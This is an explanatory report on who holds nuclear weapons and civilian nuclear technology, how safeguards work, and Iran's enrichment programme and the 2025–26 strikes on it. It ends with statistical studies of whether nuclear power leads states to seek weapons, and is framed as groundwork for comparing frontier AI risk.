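# Nuclear arsenals as a risk held by few states, and whether frontier AI risk could be held the same way

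## What nuclear arsenals and civilian nuclear technology are, and who has each

Nuclear technology uses the energy that certain heavy atoms release when they split. Governments first developed it for bombs in the 1940s, then for electricity in the 1950s. Nine states now hold nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Thirty-one countries had operating nuclear power reactors at the start of 2026, and more than fifty operate smaller reactors for research. Many countries without any reactor still use radioactive materials in hospitals and factories to find tumours, check welds or sterilise syringes.

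Eighty years of nuclear history provide evidence on whether catastrophic risk depends on how widely a technology is used or on the decisions of the few who hold its most dangerous form. This matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time, because some arguments tie its dangers to how widely people deploy it.

### Fission, warheads and delivery systems

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a suitable uranium or plutonium atom, the nucleus can split, which is called fission. Fission releases energy and two or three more neutrons, each of which can split another nucleus, creating a chain reaction. Reactor operators keep the reaction at a steady rate and use its heat to make steam. In a bomb, the reaction grows faster and faster until the material blows itself apart, all within about a millionth of a second.

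Fissile material for weapons is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Weapon designers use either highly enriched uranium, which has a far higher share of uranium-235 than ordinary reactor fuel, or plutonium chemically separated from used fuel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent body whose yearbook is a standard reference on arsenals, reprints estimates of the world's stocks of both. For 2025, SIPRI (2026) gave 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, of which 1,100 tonnes were in weapons or available for them. It gave 565 tonnes of separated plutonium, of which about three quarters was neither in weapons nor available for them and the remaining 140 tonnes were. SIPRI also says that every state with a civilian nuclear industry is capable of producing fissile material, though a country that buys its reactor fuel abroad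 would first have to build plants it does not have.

A warhead is the explosive device, and a delivery system is whatever carries it to the target, such as a ballistic or cruise missile, an aircraft with bombs, or a submarine with missiles. People often confuse the two when they compare arsenals. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a SIPRI yearbook chapter, that China now has more launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles than either Russia or the United States. Its warhead stockpile is still about a sixth the size of the American one.

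### The arsenals in January 2026

SIPRI put the world total at 12,187 nuclear warheads, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. About 9,745 of these are in military stockpiles, meaning that armed forces could use them, perhaps after some preparation. Most of the stockpiled warheads are in central storage, but about 4,012 are deployed on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on high operational alert, which means they are on ballistic missiles ready for launch at short notice.

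The warhead columns below give SIPRI's estimates, and a dash means none or a negligible number. The last column comes from *In Operation & Suspended Operation* (2026), a country-by-country list from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA is the intergovernmental body that promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material.

| State | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total, including retired | Power reactors in operation |
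|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 | 94 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 | 36 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 | 9 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 | 57 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 | 58 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 | 21 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 | 6 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Israel | – | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| All other countries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 | 415 |

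Russia and the United States own almost 86 per cent of all warheads, and the other seven states have about 1,700 in total. According to Kristensen and Korda, nearly all the warheads on high alert are also Russian or American. France and the United Kingdom keep smaller numbers on high alert, and China and India may have begun to do so occasionally. China stores the great majority of its warheads apart from the missiles that would carry them, which is why its figure in the first column is small.

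Kristensen and Korda estimate that 100 to 120 of the American bombs are at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly the United Kingdom. The table counts these bombs as American because a holder, in this report, is a state, company or person that has a dangerous capability and can decide how it is used. A country that only stores another state's bombs cannot decide how they are used.

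The total number of warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling weapons they had already retired, and they seem to be dismantling fewer each year. The stockpile of usable warheads rose by roughly 130 during 2025, though part of that rise reflects Kristensen and Korda's reassessment of Russian forces rather than new production. China did add warheads, going from about 600 to about 620. In 2021, the British government announced that it was raising its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260, and it stopped publishing how many it has.

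All of these figures are estimates, and they have become harder to make. Until recently Russia and the United States exchanged official data on their long-range nuclear forces under New START, a 2010 treaty that limited those forces. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, and the public lost that source of numbers. Analysts still have satellite imagery, budget documents, official remarks and calculations of how much fissile material each state has produced, but estimates can differ substantially. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that Russia had about 4,600 warheads in its stockpile, while Kristensen and Korda think the number is closer to 4,400, a difference about the size of India's whole arsenal.

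### Who uses civilian nuclear technology

Civilian nuclear technology covers medical isotopes, industrial radiation sources, reactors and the plants that make reactor fuel. Power reactors are the easiest part to count. The IAEA counted 413 operable reactors at the end of 2025, with a capacity of 377.1 gigawatts, according to a summary of its annual projections in the trade outlet World Nuclear News (Hunt, 2026, *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*). They supplied 8.4 per cent of the world's electricity that year. The agency's list of 17 January 2026, used in the table, has 415 reactors in 31 countries. It puts another 23 (19 in Japan and four in India) under "suspended operation", which means they have been stopped for a long time but not permanently closed.

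Bangladesh has since joined them. On 17 November 2026 engineers connected the first unit at Rooppur to the national grid for a trial of some hours, as World Nuclear News reported in *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy* (2026). That makes 32 countries, if none has dropped out since January. The process was slow and entirely public. Bangladesh reached an agreement with Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, in 2011, and a contract worth 12.65 billion dollars followed in 2015. The first concrete was poured in 2017, and fuel was on site in 2023. Russia has nuclear weapons and Bangladesh does not, and Bangladesh's own regulator licensed the reactor.

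Research reactors are smaller machines that produce neutrons for experiments, training and making isotopes, and they have spread further. *Nuclear Power in the World Today*, from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, gives about 220 of them in over 50 countries. The last exact count available, in the IAEA's *Supporting Science and Technology* (2019), was 237 reactors in 54 countries in July 2019. Countries had built some 841 in all by then. Hospitals, farms and industry use the isotopes. In nuclear medicine, doctors give patients small amounts of a radioactive substance to make an organ visible to a scanner or to attack a tumour. Suppliers ship the isotopes by air, so a hospital needs no reactor in its own country.

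Certainly more than fifty countries use nuclear medicine or industrial sources, though the exact number is much harder to establish than the number that run reactors. These uses are the closest civilian nuclear technology comes to real diffusion, the spread of a technology into wide everyday use.

Nuclear power is more concentrated than the number of countries using it suggests. The United States, China and France together have just over half of the world's power reactors. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states generate nuclear electricity, and they have 281 of the 415 reactors on the IAEA's list, or about two thirds. This overlap does not by itself show a causal link, because most of the seven are also among the world's largest economies, which would tend to have many power stations of any sort, and several were pioneers of both nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

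Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons but no power reactors. The January list includes 24 countries that generate nuclear power but have no nuclear weapons. They include South Korea with 26 reactors, Canada with 17, Ukraine with 15, and Japan with 14 and another 19 suspended.

### Two histories side by side

The world's nuclear arsenals grew through the Cold War to a peak of roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, nearly all of them American or Soviet. The total then fell steeply, and by January 2026 it was 12,187, less than a fifth of the peak.

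Nuclear power had no such collapse. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 slowed its growth in Europe and elsewhere, according to PBS NewsHour's *More countries are turning to nuclear power* (2026), but the number of reactors kept rising for a while and then levelled off. The World Nuclear Industry Status Report, an annual survey by analysts sceptical of the industry, puts the peak at 438 operating reactors in 2002. RenewEconomy reported the survey's count for 1 January 2026 as 404, about 8 per cent lower. (The IAEA's total is higher mainly because the survey excludes more reactors that have long stood idle.) Italy, Kazakhstan, Lithuania, Germany and, in May 2025, Taiwan have given up nuclear power, while other countries have adopted it.

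Nuclear reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026). Nuclear power's share of world electricity has nevertheless fallen by about half since its 1996 peak of 17.5 per cent, because other sources grew faster. About 70 reactors were under construction in April 2026. According to Hunt, the IAEA projects that capacity in 2060 will be 696 gigawatts if present policies continue and 1,284 gigawatts, or 3.4 times today's capacity, if governments carry out their plans.

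The number of warheads in the world fell by more than four fifths while nuclear power output held roughly level and ended at a record high. Warhead numbers therefore do not simply rise and fall with civilian use, which is evidence against the view that the danger from weapons tracks the size of the civilian industry.

The comparison supports few other conclusions. Most of the change in the world warhead total comes from two governments, which built up enormous stocks against each other and then cut them, so the total reflects their rivalry and is little guide to how a typical state with reactors behaves. It also doesn't show whether a civilian programme makes it easier for a new state to build its first bomb, since a first bomb barely changes a total of tens of thousands. Pakistan and North Korea carried out their first nuclear tests during the decline, in 1998 and 2006, and the world total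 kept falling.

A count of warheads is also not a good measure of danger. The total of 12,187 counts a retired warhead awaiting dismantlement the same as one on a missile that a crew could launch within minutes. A fall of four fifths in the number does not mean that nuclear war has become four fifths less likely or would do four fifths less harm.

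## What separates a civilian nuclear programme from a weapons programme

A government that wants a first bomb needs fissile material before anything else, and making that material usually takes far more industry than building the rest of the weapon. The civilian industry also enriches uranium and separates plutonium, so the difference between a power programme and a weapons programme depends on a few kinds of plant and what their operators do with the output.

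### The two routes to fissile material

Natural uranium is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, weapon designers prefer more than 90 per cent, and the IAEA classes uranium at 20 per cent or more as highly enriched. Modern plants use centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the two isotopes by their slight difference in weight. According to The Conversation's *Nuclear weapons and Iran's uranium enrichment program*, the same technology can enrich uranium for both power and weapons.

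Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. It stays in the used fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. Some countries reprocess to use the plutonium in new reactor fuel. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (Holdren, 2026) describes reprocessing as more demanding and dangerous than enrichment, and harder to conceal.

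### Which facilities bring a weapon nearer

The nuclear fuel cycle is the whole sequence from mining uranium to disposing of used fuel. Most of its stages are of little use for making a bomb without an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

| Facility | What it does | How much nearer it brings a state to a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Mine and conversion plant | Produce uranium and prepare it for enrichment | Little without an enrichment plant or a reactor |
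| Enrichment plant | Raises the share of uranium-235 | A great deal |
| Fuel factory | Makes fuel for reactors | Little |
| Light-water power reactor on imported fuel | Generates electricity | Hardly at all, especially if the supplier takes back the used fuel |
| Heavy-water reactor or large research reactor | Generates electricity or produces neutrons | Somewhat, and much more with a reprocessing plant |
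| Reprocessing plant | Separates plutonium from used fuel | A great deal |
| Hospital isotopes and sealed sources | Diagnose, treat, sterilise and measure | Hardly at all |

Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to slow the neutrons, generate most of the world's nuclear electricity. A country that imports the fuel never needs to enrich uranium. Operators must shut down most of these reactors to refuel them, so inspectors can arrange to be there. The used fuel contains plutonium, but a country without a reprocessing plant cannot extract it.

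Most radioactive materials in hospitals and factories, such as cobalt-60, cannot sustain a chain reaction in any amount. A thief could use them to contaminate a street but not to cause a nuclear explosion.

Producing isotopes is less clearly civilian than using them. Iran makes medical isotopes with a research reactor in Tehran that runs on 20 per cent enriched fuel, and it has given this as a reason to enrich to that level. Technicians extract the isotopes in hot cells, shielded rooms for handling radioactive material by remote control, which can also be used for small-scale work on plutonium. In its June 2026 report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, the IAEA said it could not confirm whether reprocessing-related work was going on at three such sites in Tehran, because its inspectors had no access. Iranian scientists had experimented with separating plutonium at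 one of them in the 1990s.

### Why most of the enrichment work comes early

Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, and can remove the uranium-238 without losing any of the seven. It must remove 860 atoms to reach 5 per cent uranium-235, another 105 to reach 20 per cent, and about 23 more to reach 60 per cent. Removing only about four more brings the uranium to weapons grade. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in the waste, but the pattern is the same.

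Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, which depend on the concentrations going in and coming out, not the type of machine. Holdren calculates that enriching uranium to 5 per cent, ordinary reactor grade, takes 71 per cent of the work needed to reach 93 per cent. The same calculation gives about 90 per cent for uranium at 20 per cent, and Holdren gives 97 per cent for uranium at 60 per cent. *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (Goldston, 2026) gives 99 per cent for uranium at 60 per cent, using a target of 90 per cent and slightly different assumptions.

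Civilian enrichment is closer to military enrichment than the percentages suggest, because reactor fuel at 5 per cent has already undergone most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. Civilian plants are also large by military standards. Holdren estimates that the centrifuges needed to fuel one big power reactor could instead enrich enough uranium for more than a dozen weapons a year.

Enrichment work is only one measure of how close a government is to a weapon. The government would have to enrich further at a plant that inspectors visit or build a secret one, and then turn the material into a working weapon. Published estimates for that last step range from a month to a year, according to Holdren. Outsiders have some chance to respond during this period if they find out in time.

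### How safeguards work, and what inspectors can miss

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to below 20 per cent.

*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that these figures include an allowance for material lost in processing, so they are not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often read them that way. Their main purpose is to set how often inspectors must visit so that nobody can divert that much material between visits. Moore is still uneasy about them. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA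 adopted that number, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money and could hardly afford this, so the figures are partly a political compromise.

A non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT must declare all its nuclear material and the design of every facility that handles it. Operators keep accounts of what arrives, what leaves and what remains. Inspectors then compare the accounts with the material itself by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers and taking samples. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls the resulting unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and it means inspectors don't have to start from nothing at each visit.

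Accounting works best for things that can be counted, such as fuel assemblies. It is weaker at plants that process powders, liquids and gases in bulk. If a reprocessing plant separated eight tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements were off by 1 per cent, the discrepancy would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Cameras and frequent inspections reduce this weakness but don't quite eliminate it.

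A larger weakness is that a state may not declare everything. Before 1991 Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked its declared sites and found the accounts in order. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to adopt. States that do must report on more of their nuclear industry, including the manufacture of centrifuges, and give inspectors access to more places. Centrifuge workshops matter because a new centrifuge contains no uranium, so ordinary material accounting does not cover it. The IAEA says that without the protocol it cannot credibly assure anyone that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material.

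Inspectors also have much less access in the countries that already have weapons. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. But in India, Israel and Pakistan, safeguards covered only particular facilities and items, and in the five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT they covered only facilities that the governments had offered for inspection. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009. Safeguards are meant to detect new nuclear-armed states and do not limit the existing ones.

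### The NPT bargain and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The NPT defines nuclear-weapon states as the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties promise not to acquire the weapons and to accept safeguards. In return they keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties promise to share the technology for it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Many non-nuclear states say the five have not kept their promise on disarmament, and the treaty's 2026 review conference failed.

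The treaty forbids non-nuclear states to make weapons, but it does not forbid them to enrich uranium or separate plutonium for peaceful purposes under safeguards, and it does not cap enrichment. Iran has long argued that its right to peaceful nuclear energy includes a right to enrich, while successive American governments have disputed this or tried to negotiate limits on Iran's enrichment. A party may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It could therefore build a civilian industry as a member, then withdraw and keep the trained staff and much of the equipment.

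The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers part of this gap by controlling trade. It was formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its 48 member governments generally require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities before they export reactors or fuel, and they are especially reluctant to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology. They also control dual-use goods, which are ordinary industrial products that could help make a weapon.

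The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own export laws. In 2008 members exempted India from the requirement that buyers accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, although India had weapons and was outside the NPT. Smugglers can also evade the controls, as the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan did when it sold centrifuge technology to Iran. Still, export controls and economics both discourage most countries from enriching their own uranium. Fuel is available on the market, and for a state with one or two reactors, buying it is usually cheaper than enriching its own.

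### Iran before the strikes

Iran, a party to the NPT, concealed its enrichment programme for many years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*. The IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, but Iran has always called its nuclear work peaceful. A 2015 agreement with six world powers limited its enrichment to 3.67 per cent in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and that April it started enriching to 60 per cent.

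The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium by 13 June 2025. Most was enriched to 5 per cent or less, but 440.9 kilograms, a little over ten significant quantities, had reached 60 per cent, a level no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has produced. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in 2025 that this material could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but that this did not mean Iran had one.

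This stock is hard to explain by the needs of Iran's only nuclear power station, at Bushehr. Russia supplies the station's one working reactor with fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, and takes the fuel back after use. Holdren estimates that all of Iran's centrifuges together could not have kept that reactor supplied. He thinks the most likely explanation is a mixture of motives: an option to build weapons, insurance against Russia cutting off fuel, and a start on making fuel for future reactors. The third motive would justify some enrichment, but power reactors don't need uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Goldston calculates that the 60 per cent uranium took about half of the enrichment work that went into Iran's stockpile, and concludes that producing it was a major commitment, not just a gesture.

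### Strikes and the loss of continuity of knowledge

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, because for years it had failed to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

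Inspectors regained some access that autumn. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed on steps for resuming inspections, and in November Grossi reported in the IAEA's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (2025) that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities. On 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution on Iran, the Iranian government declared the September agreement over.

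In February 2026 the agency saw on satellite images that vehicles were regularly moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. It asked to inspect the tunnels but did not get access. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, this time in a wider war that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Satellite images later showed damage to the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor.

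The IAEA reported in June that it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, how highly enriched it was or where it was. Inspectors should normally check highly enriched material every month, but by then they had not seen Iran's for almost a year. Rebuilding the record will be hard even if they return. If they found less than 440.9 kilograms, they would need to work out whether the rest was under rubble, lost in the bombing or somewhere else.

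In June 2025, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there on the day the first strikes began and had to cancel. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Under the rules Iran abandoned in 2021, it would have had to give the agency design information once it decided to build the plant.

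It is uncertain whether the strikes made an Iranian bomb less likely. They clearly reduced Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium, but they also ended most of the inspections that would have shown what remained. Holdren argues that the 2026 attacks surely increased Iran's incentive to build a weapon. Air strikes also can't easily destroy its engineers' knowledge or any hidden centrifuges. According to Holdren, American officials' public remarks leave open the possibility that Iran could recover enough of its 60 per cent enriched uranium for a weapon within a month.

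### The position at the end of 2026

A ceasefire took hold on 8 April 2026, and in June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war. American officials said it required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). The two governments missed their own 17 August deadline to agree on the nuclear programme and the lifting of sanctions.

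The IAEA's board then referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September, by 23 votes to 3. The agency's statute requires the board to report non-compliance, but it had repeatedly put this off for over a year to give Iran time, as the United States and its European allies noted in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The previous referral, in 2006, led to several rounds of sanctions. This one probably won't, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China voted against it and can veto any action by the council. Inspectors depend on governments to act on the violations they report.

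In November Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack. Inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that Iran would not send its enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). On 1 December President Trump said that the United States was no longer seeking an agreement (Xinhua, *Trump says US no longer seeking agreement with Iran*, 2026). Days later Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that his country was still willing to negotiate if the Americans were sincere, and was also ready for another war (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

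### Nuclear latency

A state has nuclear latency if it could build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but has not built one. Latency varies by degree. Japan has both enrichment and reprocessing technology, and owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have enrichment plants. All four are in the NPT and accept inspections, and none has Iran's record of concealment. Many other industrial countries have the scientists and the money but no enrichment or reprocessing plants, so they would need years to build a weapon.

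Some governments may want latency rather than a bomb, since latency can deter enemies or strengthen a negotiating position without the penalties for having a bomb. Iran's experience suggests that latency can also endanger the state that has it. Two nuclear-armed states attacked Iran when it was close to having a weapon but, as far as anyone has shown, did not have one.

Nine states could use a nuclear weapon today, but more could acquire one within a few years. Nuclear power stations alone bring few countries close to a weapon, because most countries that run them buy their fuel from abroad. Statistical studies disagree on whether having power stations makes a government more likely to seek weapons. Enrichment and reprocessing plants bring a country much closer, and a few leaders in a country that has one could decide to build a bomb long before other governments found out.

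## Whether civilian nuclear power makes states more likely to build weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 there were at most seven. That count includes India, which had carried out a single test, and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

Many people expected civilian nuclear power to lead more states to build nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Power and Nuclear Bombs* (1980), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, argued that no policy against proliferation could work while governments remained committed to nuclear power. Most governments did remain committed, yet according to Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, a new state has acquired nuclear weapons only about once every seven years on average. North Korea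 was the last, in 2006. Even fewer states might have acquired them without civilian nuclear power, so researchers have looked for its effect by comparing states that had civilian programmes with states that did not.

### How many states sought nuclear weapons

Many of these studies use a list by the political scientist Christopher Way, which separates states that explored nuclear weapons from states that pursued them. A state explored them if its leaders seriously considered building them. It pursued them if it took an important step toward building them, such as making a cabinet-level decision or developing equipment that has no other use.

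Seventeen states on the list pursued nuclear weapons between 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, and 2009. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017), an earlier study by the same author, sorts them by whether they succeeded and whether they had an energy programme, meaning at least one power reactor operating or under construction. The table shows each state's status in the last year of its effort, or in 2017 for Iran and Syria, whose efforts may not have ended.

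| Outcome | Energy programme | No energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired nuclear weapons | France, India, Pakistan, South Africa | China, Israel, North Korea |
| Did not acquire them | Argentina, Brazil, Iran, South Korea, Taiwan | Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya, Syria |

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had built their first weapons before 1954. In all, 20 states have pursued the bomb and ten have acquired it. South Africa dismantled its weapons around 1990, which leaves nine. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up warheads, but these were Soviet ones left on their territory in 1991. Romania, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia explored building weapons but went no further.

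These numbers make Kennedy's forecast look more plausible, since the total would have reached his upper figure, though some decades late, if all 20 states had succeeded. But Miller also lists 28 states, a few of which no longer exist, that had a nuclear energy programme at some time before 2010 and never pursued weapons. Several of them faced serious military threats, including Finland, Japan and both Germanys.

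### Evidence that civilian cooperation adds to the risk

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) presents the best-known statistical case against civilian nuclear trade. It analyses more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one state promised to supply another with nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Fuhrmann found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one. The effect was stronger for countries that also faced security threats.

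It makes sense that civilian help matters more when a country faces threats. The help gives the country trained people and equipment, so a weapons programme would cost less. A government that fears an attack may be more tempted to use that advantage than one with no dangerous enemy.

Fuhrmann found that, beyond enrichment and reprocessing, even help that suppliers usually regard as harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor, raised the likelihood of a weapons programme. He also describes how peaceful assistance contributed to the Indian and Pakistani programmes, and concludes that no kind of nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof.

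Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar result for IAEA aid in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). As Miller summarises it, states that received the agency's technical help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. This is awkward for the IAEA because it also inspects states' nuclear programmes.

Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor responded to Fuhrmann's article the following year, and Fuhrmann replied in the same exchange (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010, in *Correspondence*). In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), Kroenig studied a narrower category, sensitive nuclear assistance, which covers transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. Kroenig also found that recipients were more likely to proliferate. The two findings are compatible, but they point to different policies. If only sensitive assistance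 matters, suppliers can sell reactors fairly safely as long as they withhold a few technologies, whereas withholding those technologies would not be enough if Fuhrmann is right.

A civilian nuclear agreement may also come before a weapons programme without having caused it. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to sign such agreements, because they give it access to equipment and training.

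### Evidence on power reactors

Miller's 2017 study examines the narrower question of whether having or building nuclear power stations makes a weapons programme more likely. It leaves out research reactors, partly because many countries that have one never developed nuclear power. It also leaves out agreements that produced no power station. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but had not begun building a reactor by 2003.

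Those countries include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, all of which pursued weapons at some point. Each of them can count towards a link between civilian cooperation and weapons in Fuhrmann's data, depending on whether the cooperation or the pursuit of weapons came first. In Miller's data, they count as states that sought the bomb without an energy programme. So the two studies can reach different conclusions about the danger of civilian nuclear technology from the same historical facts.

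For each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, Miller recorded whether the country had a nuclear energy programme and whether it began pursuing weapons the following year. The one-year gap makes it less likely that a reactor ordered for a weapons programme will be mistaken for a cause of that programme. Miller tried two definitions of an energy programme, and they gave opposite results.

| Definition of an energy programme | Yearly rate of starting a weapons programme, with an energy programme | Yearly rate without one |
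|---|---|---|
| Power reactor in operation | 0.17% (592 country-years) | 0.25% (5,606 country-years) |
| Power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% (780 country-years) | 0.20% (5,418 country-years) |

Under the broader definition, states with energy programmes started weapons programmes at more than twice the rate of other states. Jim Green, editor of the newsletter Nuclear Monitor, emphasises this result (Green, in *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons*) and accuses Miller of playing down the results that contradict the study's conclusion. Green also calls the difference statistically significant, which is wrong by the usual standard. If energy programmes made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, and researchers normally require less than one in twenty.

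But Green's point about the definition is reasonable, because training, contracts and imported equipment arrive years before a reactor starts up. A study that ignores reactors under construction misses much of the help a civilian programme could give. A definition that includes them is a better test of whether nuclear power spreads the means to make weapons.

Miller answers that states with nuclear power differ from other states in many ways. For example, they tend to be richer and more industrial, and an industrial state can build a bomb more easily whether or not it has nuclear power. Miller therefore ran nine regressions, statistical models that estimate the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Each paired one of three measures of an energy programme with one of three sets of controls. The controls included income, industrial capacity, military disputes and alliances with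 nuclear-armed states.

In seven of the nine models, states with energy programmes were less likely to pursue weapons, but none of the results was statistically significant. With the broad definition and controls for income and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 40 per cent higher for states with an energy programme, a difference that chance could easily explain. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

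The results on whether weapons programmes succeed are also inconclusive. Of the nine states that had an energy programme when their weapons programme ended, four acquired weapons (44 per cent), compared with three of the eight others (37.5 per cent). North Korea is hard to classify, because an international consortium briefly worked on power reactors there in the early 2000s. If it counts as having an energy programme, the figures become 50 and 28.5 per cent. Two other lists of weapons programmes mostly show higher success rates for states without an energy programme.

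### What a few cases can change

The percentages for starting a weapons programme are based on very few events. A rate of 0.51 per cent over 780 country-years amounts to four new programmes, and 0.20 per cent over 5,418 country-years amounts to 11. The first rate is about 2.5 times the second.

Iran is one of the four, although work on its power reactor at Bushehr had stopped because of the war with Iraq when its weapons programme began. If Iran moved to the other group, the ratio would fall to about 1.7 (3/780 against 12/5,418). If a second state moved too, it would fall to about 1.1, and the groups would barely differ. But Miller names five states whose energy programmes came before their weapons programmes (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan), and counting five instead of four would raise the ratio to more than three.

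The result under the narrower definition is even more fragile, because the rate of 0.17 per cent comes from a single state, Argentina. Pakistan's first power reactor began operating in December 1972, eleven months after the government launched its weapons programme. If the reactor had opened early enough to count, the rate would have been 0.34 per cent for states with a working reactor and 0.23 per cent for the rest, and working reactors would have appeared to go with more weapons programmes rather than fewer.

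Scholars also disagree about whether some of these programmes existed. They still debate, for example, whether Argentina ever intended to build a bomb. Governments keep weapons programmes secret, so the starting dates are often uncertain too.

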